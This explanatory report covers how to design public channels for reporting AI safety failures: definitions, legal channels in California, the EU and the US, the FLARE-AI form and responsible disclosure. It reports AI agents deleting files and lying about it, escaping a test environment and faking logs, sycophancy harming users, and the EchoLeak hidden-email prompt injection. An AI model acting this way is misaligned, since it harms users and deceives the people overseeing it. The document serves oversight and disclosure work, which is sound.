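# Designing public channels for reporting AI safety failures

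## What a public reporting channel is and who runs one

A public reporting channel for AI safety failures is a service that lets anyone who has seen an AI system behave in a way relevant to safety report what happened. The organisation that runs it, called the operator, collects these reports, decides which to keep, passes some of them to people who can act, and may publish totals. Aviation and medicine have had systems like this for decades, but AI has only parts of one. An insider at an AI company can report anonymously to the European Union, and any member of the public can report a catastrophe to the state of California, but a person whose chatbot or software agent has failed in some smaller way has few places to report it.

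In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication, and complaints soon appeared online. OpenAI had withdrawn it by 29 April. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI missed the problem before release and noticed it because enough people were posting about the same fault.

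That was partly luck, because the fault touched nearly everyone who used the product and made for funny or alarming screenshots that spread. At about the same time, threads on Reddit, some posted weeks before the April update, described severe mental-health crises in people whose "spiritual delusions" ChatGPT seemed to have fed. OpenAI had published no comparable account of these cases when Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2025. The obvious explanation is that a rollback could not fix them. As a second explanation, Dai and colleagues speculate that likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people had the same trouble, whereas Reddit threads and magazine features presented each case as one person's story.

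A developer (the company that built the system) tests a model before release and can monitor how people use it afterwards. Testing finds the failures that somebody thought to test for, while monitoring can also reveal uses that nobody predicted. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, sorts batches of conversations with the company's Claude models into clusters and labels them. But a conversation log doesn't show what happens after the user closes the window, such as a patient giving up a medicine or a file turning out to be missing the next morning. People who know about these later events can report them.

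Older industries offer some evidence that extra reporters add information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that someone else had also filed. Those reporters were trained and were describing physical events, so the finding applies only loosely to members of the public describing a chatbot. Dai and colleagues concede that public reports may be noisy, that organised groups may try to game the system, and that many people will never hear of a channel or will find it too much trouble to use. They think only a working channel can show how serious these problems are.

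### An invented example, and the basic terms

The following invented example recurs throughout. A non-profit with two reviewers runs a public channel and receives 1,000 reports a month. If each reviewer works 20 eight-hour days a month, they have about 19 minutes of reviewer time per report, with no time for anything else. One report comes from a nurse at a small hospital that uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to manage staff schedules. The agent deleted a rota and, when the nurse asked about it, said it had not.

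A *report* is one submission describing something an AI system did, whether or not harm followed. Whoever submits it, here the nurse, is the *reporter*. In some channels, the reporter may be an AI agent.

A *flaw* is behaviour or a condition in an AI system that can break a safety, security or similar policy. This definition follows the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), the text of an American bill on AI flaws, under which a flaw is "not dependent on the presence of malicious intent or related harm". An *incident* is an event in which an AI system has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The missing rota is an incident, and the flaw is whatever in the agent lets it delete a file unasked and then deny it. Every other hospital running the same version presumably has the same flaw, even if it has lost nothing yet.

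A *hazard* is a condition or situation that could lead to an incident, such as an agent with permission to delete the only copy of a rota. Usage varies. Wei and Heim treat flaws as hazards inside the system that become dangerous once the system interacts with the outside world, and they count *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed a national hub that would adopt the OECD's definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard", because no universal ones exist, and would accept reports of both confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm. The definitions a channel adopts determine which events people can report to it. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent had caused major harm, so a channel that accepted only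 reports of harm would have missed most of them.

An *anonymous* report is one whose author even the operator cannot identify. With a *confidential* report, the operator can identify the author but promises not to reveal the name. Confidentiality protects the author less, since somebody can steal the name or a court can demand it, but it lets a reviewer call the nurse back to ask which version of the agent the hospital runs. Wei and Heim find that fear of reprisal is a main reason people do not report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. They also find that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up difficult or impossible.

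### From single reports to action

Dai and colleagues argue that collecting reports is not enough. In their framework, *aggregated individual reporting*, people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. The operator combines these reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and is responsible for acting on certain findings. Every report has to concern one identified system, because complaints about AI in general cannot show that a particular product has a particular fault. The operator has to keep combining reports because both the product and the ways people use it change.

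Two American systems illustrate what the second part contributes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to the banks, which must respond to the complainant. But Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from the database as a whole, even though outside researchers had found troubling patterns in it. In the vaccine reporting system VAERS, by contrast, no single report of a side effect matters much. Its staff look for side effects that turn up unusually often after a given vaccine, and a high count leads to further investigation. In the invented example, the non-profit can learn very little from one deleted rota, but thirty in a month, all involving the same agent and following the same software update, would justify a call to the developer.

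The framework sorts operators by their relation to the system, and the hospital example has room for all of them.

The developer can run the channel itself. It knows when it released each update, can quickly pull more data to check a suspicion, and can fix the product or revert to an earlier version. No one else can do all of this. But the developer can also define the channel's scope so narrowly that awkward reports fall outside it, ignore what the reports show, or keep the findings to itself.

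An organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital, can run a channel for its own staff and patients. Dai and colleagues imagine a hospital group that collects reports on an AI tool for writing up consultations and finds that the tool keeps making errors in notes on visits about pregnancy complications. The group can give its maternity staff temporary rules for using the tool and send the evidence to the company that makes it, but it cannot repair the tool itself. A small hospital with one agent and one lost rota may also never receive enough reports to recognise a pattern.

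An outsider, whether a government body, a campaign group or the non-profit in the example, can gather reports from many hospitals at once and has no obligations to the developer. But it knows almost nothing beyond what reporters tell it, and has to rely on publicity or the law to get anything changed. Results so far are mixed. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect data on YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that users who did not speak English were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Fairfare gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, and its statistics helped bring about legislation. Funding is also a difficulty. Foundations pay for many such projects, and some stop, as the browser extension UberCheats did.

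In June 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that met all three conditions. Most existing systems meet only the first.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and used their findings to identify seven dimensions that the designers of any reporting system have to decide on. The right-hand column below applies these to the invented non-profit.

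| Dimension | Options | The invented non-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety; accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Anyone submits; the non-profit receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | All of these |
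| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, or anonymous on request |
| Action after reporting | Sharing information, disclosing it, audit, regulatory action | Sharing with developers, publishing totals |

The policy goal constrains most of the other choices. A system for learning needs people to volunteer their own mistakes, which they will not do if a fine may follow. Holding people accountable requires names, evidence and the power to compel cooperation. These needs conflict, and Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals. They suggest that a government wanting both may need to build two systems. The US aviation regulator partly did this when it handed a confidential reporting system to NASA, which has no power over airlines.

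Copying a good design does not guarantee participation. The railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also under NASA, but only 23 of some 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation rather than rail, because AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their workforce has almost no unions of the kind that helped run several of the aviation programmes.

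Which incidents a mandatory system collects depends on what the law requires companies to report. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American state data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in states with that exemption did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that changed their laws to require reporting in such cases had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

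Wei and Heim favour accepting reports from a wide range of people, since knowledge of AI failures is scattered among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users. They cite an earlier proposal by Raji and colleagues for a system of citizen reports that would enable regulators to audit companies. They also cite Dixon and Frase, who argued in 2024 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for a federated system in which many bodies, including non-profits, collect reports using one standard. The argument for including citizens is strongest for failures like the nurse's, which no company has a duty to disclose and no journalist will hear about. However, Wei and Heim warn that ordinary product complaints can swamp a channel, and 19 minutes per report leaves no spare time to deal with them.

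### Companies, databases and collections

Consumers usually report a product problem to the seller. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, they had told the retailer or service provider in 81 per cent of cases, the manufacturer in 26 per cent and a government agency in 10 per cent. The nurse will probably tell the hospital's IT desk, and perhaps the firm that supplied the agent. She may not know whose model the agent runs on.

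In mid-2025, Wei and Heim found that some developers had no channel for reporting harm and that existing forms did not always record what the harm was. China has required providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems since August 2023. California now requires developers of the largest models to publish a way for people to contact them, but it does not have to be a reporting form.

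The AI Incident Database is the best known of several independent collections. Volunteers and members of the public submit alleged incidents, and editors filter them and publish the result. The AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database work in much the same way, while the OECD's monitor crawls the news automatically. These collections are useful for seeing what sorts of things go wrong, but most entries are news events, and many describe how somebody used an AI system rather than how the system failed. For example, the latest entry when Dai and colleagues looked was about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. A smaller failure, such as a deleted rota in a small hospital, is unlikely to reach the news, so these collections would probably miss it.

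METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, keeps a narrower and more detailed list. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, and an AI model places each case within its tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

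If the nurse's agent acted knowingly, it is the kind of case METR collects. But METR's 44 cases came from its own evaluations (18), Anthropic's published system cards (21), an OpenAI blog post (3) and companies that shared cases anonymously (2). Apart from the cases METR found in its own tests, developers chose to disclose every case on the list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. A public channel would be one way to find some of them.

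### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, created the first of the official channels that matter here. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) records. It directs the state's Office of Emergency Services, Cal OES, to provide a mechanism through which both developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident". A report has four required items:

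1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with a developer's internal use of a frontier model.

The state's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where both groups can file confidentially.

The second item requires knowledge of the statute, and the fourth requires information that an outsider can rarely know. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure that no user can check.

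The larger obstacle is the threshold. An event counts as a critical safety incident in four cases:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
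- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic" incident is a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control in that incident. The nurse's report meets none of these conditions.

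California's position was that a far more serious event also fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fourth case in the definition is the only one that doesn't require injury or damage, and it looks the closest fit. An independent review of 26 August, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, described agents that faked tool calls and manipulated log files, but the deception would also have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That August, OpenAI itself called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

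Cal OES must review the reports that developers file, but it can choose whether to review a report from the public, even one that qualifies. California's public-records law does not apply to either kind of report, so journalists and researchers cannot use it to obtain them. The legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The annual report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a valid report from a member of the public could go unread and be missing from the totals.

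### The European Union

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, runs three reporting channels. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) compares them, and they differ mainly in who may use them and whether users must give their name.

The whistleblower tool opened at the end of November 2025. Pingen's (2026) *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask anonymous reporters follow-up questions, which removes much of the usual drawback of anonymity. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted at the launch that legal protection against retaliation would apply only from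 August 2026.

Members of the public can use the complaints tool, which is not anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. Complainants must identify themselves and allege an infringement of the AI Act, so the tool is unsuitable for simply reporting something odd. A third channel, for companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model, also requires identification, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* page.

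If the nurse worked in the EU, it is not obvious which of these she could use. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes the tool as a service for people professionally connected to the *providers* of models and systems. The Commission's complaints page describes it as open to people connected to "providers or deployers", which would include her, because her hospital is a deployer. If the first description is right, she would have to use the complaints tool and give her name. Even then, a national authority might be responsible for her case. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, along with those inside very large online platforms and search engines, and that national authorities oversee the rest. The AI Office can forward a complaint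 to a national authority.

Separately, Article 73 of the AI Act obliges providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators, as Wei and Heim described it in July 2025, before it applied. The definition covers violations of rights as well as threats to safety, and a company may file an incomplete first report and add to it later. The Commission can also request information from companies. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, some of them about safety and security. By late November, Uuk (2026) had reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

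### A national database of flaws in the United States

The United States has no federal channel of this kind yet, but a bill in Congress would create one. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, H.R. 9333, on 18 June 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and either create a national database of them or adapt an existing database. NIST already runs the National Vulnerability Database, which organisations around the world use to track security holes in software.

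The bill provides a database for flaws, but for incidents NIST would only convene interested parties to consider a process for voluntary tracking and to assess whether it would be useful and worth the cost. Under this text, the database could include the defect in the nurse's agent, but there might be nowhere to report the lost rota.

It is unclear whether she could file at all. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes a programme through which developers disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The committee's text sets no such limit, includes civil society groups in the design, and leaves NIST to work out the reporting process.

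The House science committee approved the bill as part of a package, according to its announcement, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. In September 2026, Beyer and nine other members were still pressing House leaders to act on AI bills that committees had already cleared. If H.R. 9333 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

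Another House proposal could affect California's channel. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 draft that would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government and would bar states from regulating the development of frontier models. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

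## Deciding what to ask for and where reports should go

When a hospital's AI agent deletes a staff rota, the developer will usually have to reproduce the failure to fix it. To do that, the developer needs to know which version the hospital runs, what the nurse had typed and which files the agent could reach. But the nurse also has to rebuild the rota, and each extra question makes her more likely to close the page before sending a report.

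In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source form they designed for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security bodies, incident databases and universities. People who file reports wanted few questions but recipients wanted many, and the form is designed around this trade-off.

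### How much to ask

The shortest of the 12 forms has 7 fields and the longest has 53. The table shows eight of the forms, with FLARE-AI's in the last row. CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for security vulnerabilities, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The "Kinds of information" column counts the subjects a form covers, such as the date, the severity or the steps to reproduce the failure.

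| System | Required fields | Fields in all | Kinds of information | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Google's form for AI security bugs | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| OECD framework (not yet a public form) | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
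| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

A longer form doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of information. MITRE's form has 53 fields covering 19 kinds, while the OECD's has 29 fields covering 21. MITRE's form may collect more detail on each kind, but it also gives reporters more fields to work through.

Longpre and colleagues did not measure how many reports are lost when a form is longer, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the non-profit's short form brings in 1,000 reports a month, and developers can reproduce the failure in 20 per cent of them, or 200. If a longer form makes 40 per cent of reporters give up, and developers can reproduce the failure in 45 per cent of the remaining 600 reports, that gives 270. If a fraction *d* of reporters give up, and developers can reproduce a share *s* of short reports and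 *l* of long ones, the longer form yields more reproducible reports when (1 − *d*) × *l* is greater than *s*, which in this example means *l* must exceed one third.

That calculation assumes the operator mainly wants to reproduce faults. If it wants to notice patterns, the longer form does worse, because the operator receives eighteen reports of rotas deleted after the same update instead of thirty. A reviewer can spot that cluster from just the product, the date and the type of failure. The people who give up are also unlikely to be a random sample. A security researcher who files reports every month will probably finish a long form, while a nurse at the end of a shift may not. A short required core followed by optional questions avoids most of this loss, and Longpre and colleagues chose this design.

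### Five problems with existing channels

Longpre and colleagues group their survey findings into five problems, starting with the difficulty of finding a reporting channel. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and developers often keep two or three addresses for different kinds of report. The rules also vary in ways that matter to a nervous reporter. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only 3 allow anonymity, 9 offer some way to make a report public, and 8 share reports with other organisations.

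The second problem is scope. Google, for example, distinguishes four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bug programme. Reporting systems also use different categories, so a report that fits one database may need reclassifying for another.

The third problem is missing detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location, which can affect which laws apply. Most forms have a field for the model's name and leave the rest to free text.

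Fourth, reports tend to stay with the organisation that receives them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both. A researcher who wants to warn every affected developer therefore has to contact each one separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

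Software security dealt with a similar problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder, the affected companies and often a neutral go-between agree on who learns of a flaw and when. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, AI has not yet developed such a culture, and companies have relied on in-house teams and approved contractors. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors to build that culture. The proposal includes a standard flaw report, a commitment by developers not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone able to act on it. Recipients could include suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services and app makers, and the public would be told last.

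The fifth problem is that only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave people guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

### FLARE-AI's form, step by step

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

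If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the ordinary submission stops. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which of four types the report belongs to: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. Reporters therefore don't need to know these terms. The nurse would answer yes to the first question and probably no to the second, so her report would be classified as a real-world incident.

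In the second step, reporters identify the AI system and can leave contact details. What they see after that depends on their earlier answers. Questions about attackers appear only if the reporter says someone could misuse the flaw. Selecting a product brings up links to its developer's usage policies, and selecting "psychological" harm brings up narrower choices such as harassment.

Longpre and colleagues' design requires six fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. (Elsewhere, their paper gives the number as six to eight.) The identifier need not be a name, since contact details are optional and the design includes hashing, which turns an identifier into a code. Optional questions bring the total to as many as 30 and cover, for example, session numbers, steps to reproduce the failure, who was affected, supporting files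 and whether the reporter plans to publish.

How often a failure occurs is an optional detail, but it matters more for AI than for most software because the same request can produce different results each time. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a system's outputs state how often the bad output appears. If a researcher gives a test copy of the scheduling agent the same request 50 times and it deletes the file 4 times, the observed rate is 8 per cent. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent, but the developer at least learns that one run without a deletion proves little. The nurse has seen the failure once and shouldn't try to reproduce it on a live rota, so the form has to accept "once" as an answer.

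Some of the form's wording changed after security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had found. They wanted an "unknown" option for details they could not see and a space to describe each attached file. Other experts objected that the label "policy violations" sounded like an admission by the reporter, so it became "potential policy violations". Academics pointed out that a chatbot's flattery may look minor for one user but be serious across millions, and the form now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society.

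The people consulted were all experts of some kind, mostly from North America or Europe, so it is still unknown how well the form works for a nurse. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up triage (sorting reports by urgency and deciding who should handle them), and they leave both questions to future work. Their view that a short core brings in more reports is plausible, and the security researchers they consulted shared it, but it is based on experience rather than a trial.

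When the reporter has finished, the software turns the answers into a JSON-LD file. JSON is plain text in which every value has a label, so another program can find the severity or the date without interpreting prose. "LD" stands for linked data, which adds connections such as a link from a model's name to its developer's website. The paper's sample report describes an attack that extracted part of the weights of OpenAI models through the company's programming interface. It rates the severity as "high" and the prevalence as "uncommon", and lists "developers" among those affected. An incident database can load the file directly, and conversion software can rearrange the answers into the layout CERT/CC uses.

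### Sending the report on

By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep the report on its server. Reporters can simply download the file, or they can choose recipients from a list of dozens. The software pre-selects some based on the reporter's answers: the developer of the named model, CERT/CC for a security hole, an incident database for a harm that has already happened. The reporter makes the final choice.

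This depends heavily on the model's name, which is often what the reporter knows least about. Longpre and Appel note that companies build general-purpose models into their products, often without the public's knowledge. The nurse's report would reach the agent's supplier, but someone at the non-profit would have to find out whose model the agent ran on before the model's developer or other hospitals' suppliers could learn of the flaw.

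The working system also does less than the design describes. When Zhu and colleagues released the demo on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Selecting any other organisation produced only an entry on a list and a file that the reporter still had to send. It is unclear whether delivery has expanded since, so reporters can't assume that an organisation they selected has received anything.

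Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one of the connections, which links FLARE-AI to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. Experts there review each report from FLARE-AI and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, so that users of the affected software can look it up.

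Somebody has to keep the list of destinations current. CISA had used VINCE since 2020, but on 17 September 2026 it moved to its own platform, VINCE-NT, and asked organisations to submit vulnerabilities there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026). An operator that had been sending reports to CISA through VINCE would have had to change the address.

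Sending a report through FLARE-AI does not satisfy a legal duty to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes informal sharing of safety information from incident reporting, which it defines as formally notifying a public authority of an event that meets set criteria. Longpre and colleagues place FLARE-AI on the informal side, as a coordination tool that does not prepare submissions for regulators. An operator should state this on the form, because a hospital might otherwise wrongly think it had met its obligation.

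### What an agent failure needs in addition

Users can often see a chatbot's failure in its answer, but with an agent they may see only the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the computer's system until the machine was unusable. The paper looks for causes in the AI system itself (its training, its standing instructions and the code connecting the model to its tools), in the circumstances (the task, the tools and the information available), and in errors the agent made in handling its inputs.

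Applied to the rota, their approach suggests several explanations. The nurse's request may have been ambiguous, or the supplier may have given the agent a power to delete files that it didn't need. Perhaps the connecting code never passed the confirmation of the deletion back to the model, in which case the later denial was a mistake. Or the agent's written reasoning may contain a plan to conceal what had happened. The nurse would see the same thing in every case, but each calls for a different repair. To tell them apart, an investigator needs three sorts of evidence:

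- **Activity logs:** the instructions the agent received, the outside information it read, its written reasoning, its actions and its replies, with times.
- **System details:** the exact model and version, links to public documentation, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies.
- **Tools used:** the name and version of each tool, what it allowed the agent to do, what access it required and what data it collected about the user.

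Even complete logs may not explain a failure, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at an action, as Ezell and colleagues caution.

The nurse has almost none of this. Ezell and colleagues would include the non-sensitive parts in the report. Developers would keep the rest for investigators who ask, including full logs, records of what changed in each version, and the state of each tool before and after the failure. For the rota, the tool records might show which files existed at 7:00 and which at 7:05.

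Developers don't keep logs forever. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in August 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. If the non-profit takes six weeks to reach the nurse's report, the log may be gone. Its reviewers should therefore first look for the date and session number and ask the supplier to preserve the log. OpenAI's feedback process already accepts a conversation number for finding the log, and a report button inside a product could supply one automatically. If the nurse's report includes this number, she may not need to attach a transcript, which could expose her and her colleagues.

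### Material that is illegal to possess

Some offences, known as strict liability offences, do not depend on intent. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing or submitting evidence may be illegal when it contains child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Someone who attached such an image to a report about a faulty image generator could be committing an offence. The operator that stored it might be committing another, and automatic routing could send copies to a dozen more organisations.

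The question therefore has to come before any box where a reporter can type or attach something. Longpre and colleagues put it third among the opening questions in their main text but first in their appendix, and first is safer. Someone who answers yes should see an explanation and a link to the proper authority, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. An operator elsewhere needs to find its national equivalent and take legal advice before opening the channel.

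Because a reporter may answer no without thinking, FLARE-AI shows the guidance again if the reporter later selects sexualisation, harm to children or human rights as the impact. Developers also wanted reporters to confirm, just before sending, that they had attached no such material.

Turning these reports away may mean the operator never learns which model produced the material. To keep that information, the child-safety experts proposed sending the evidence to the authority and a separate report, without the material, to FLARE-AI. Some would remove free text from the second report, since a detailed description might itself be illegal, and leave only the model's name and a flag showing that someone had raised the problem. The non-profit could then count such cases without holding any of the material.

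### Flaws that attackers could use

A report that is legal to hold can still be dangerous if it would teach readers how to attack a system. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, which dealt with it. If they had published the working email first, anyone could have used it until then. Ezell and colleagues complain that the public notices still omit the details needed to work out why Copilot followed the instructions. Those details would help outside investigators, but publishing them before the flaw was repaired would have helped attackers too.

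Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (27 August 2026) offers a usable test for when to tell the developer first. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. It generally tells the developer about such flaws before the public, and generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. Without a time limit, a developer could keep users uninformed indefinitely.

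Transluce decides case by case how to disclose behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or bad responses to people in mental distress. Delaying publication makes less sense for these flaws because they often have no quick fix, and publicity may help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much. Transluce may also skip advance notice to developers with a record of retaliating against researchers. It may never publish some dangerous details, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers.

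A public channel has less control over publication than Transluce, which applies the policy to its own discoveries. Someone who reports a flaw to a public channel may post it online the same evening. Developers and coordinating bodies told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a reporter has published or is about to, but of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC and Google ask for this on their forms. If the attack is already public, keeping the report confidential protects hardly anyone, and warning users becomes more urgent.

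The lost rota, as the nurse describes it, would not be a reason to delay publication. But suppose she had noticed that the agent deleted the rota after reading a shift request containing a line of hidden text. Anyone able to send a shift request to that hospital, or to another using the same agent, could then cause the same deletion. The non-profit should privately tell the supplier, and any other developer whose product is likely to share the flaw, before it publishes the method.

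### The nurse's report, filled in

The code for FLARE-AI's form is open-source, so the non-profit could run its own version and add the questions about agents. The table shows how the nurse might complete it. The marks are judgements about the nurse's report specifically, and some fields have two.

| Field | The nurse's answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material? | No | Necessary | Keeps illegal material out |
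| Harm already caused? | Yes | Necessary | Determines the type of report |
| Could someone misuse it? | No | Necessary | Shows whether the developer should hear first |
| Contact details | Private email address | Useful, risky | Allows questions, but identifies her |
| Product | Name of the scheduling agent | Necessary | Groups similar reports and points to the supplier |
| Model and version | Unknown; product updated on Monday | Useful | Helps the developer reproduce the failure |
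| Date and time | Tuesday, soon after 7 a.m. | Necessary | Helps to locate the log |
| Country | Given | Useful | Laws and authorities differ |
| Hospital and ward | Left blank | Risky | Few people there could have written the report |
| Type of flaw and impact | Deleted a file unasked and denied it; disrupted staffing | Necessary | Makes the report countable |
| Description | Three sentences on the request, the deletion and the denial | Necessary, risky | Explains the failure, but may name colleagues |
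| Expected behaviour | Keep the rota unless told to delete it | Useful | Separates a fault from a misunderstanding |
| How often? | Once; not tried again | Useful | Suggests how hard it will be to reproduce |
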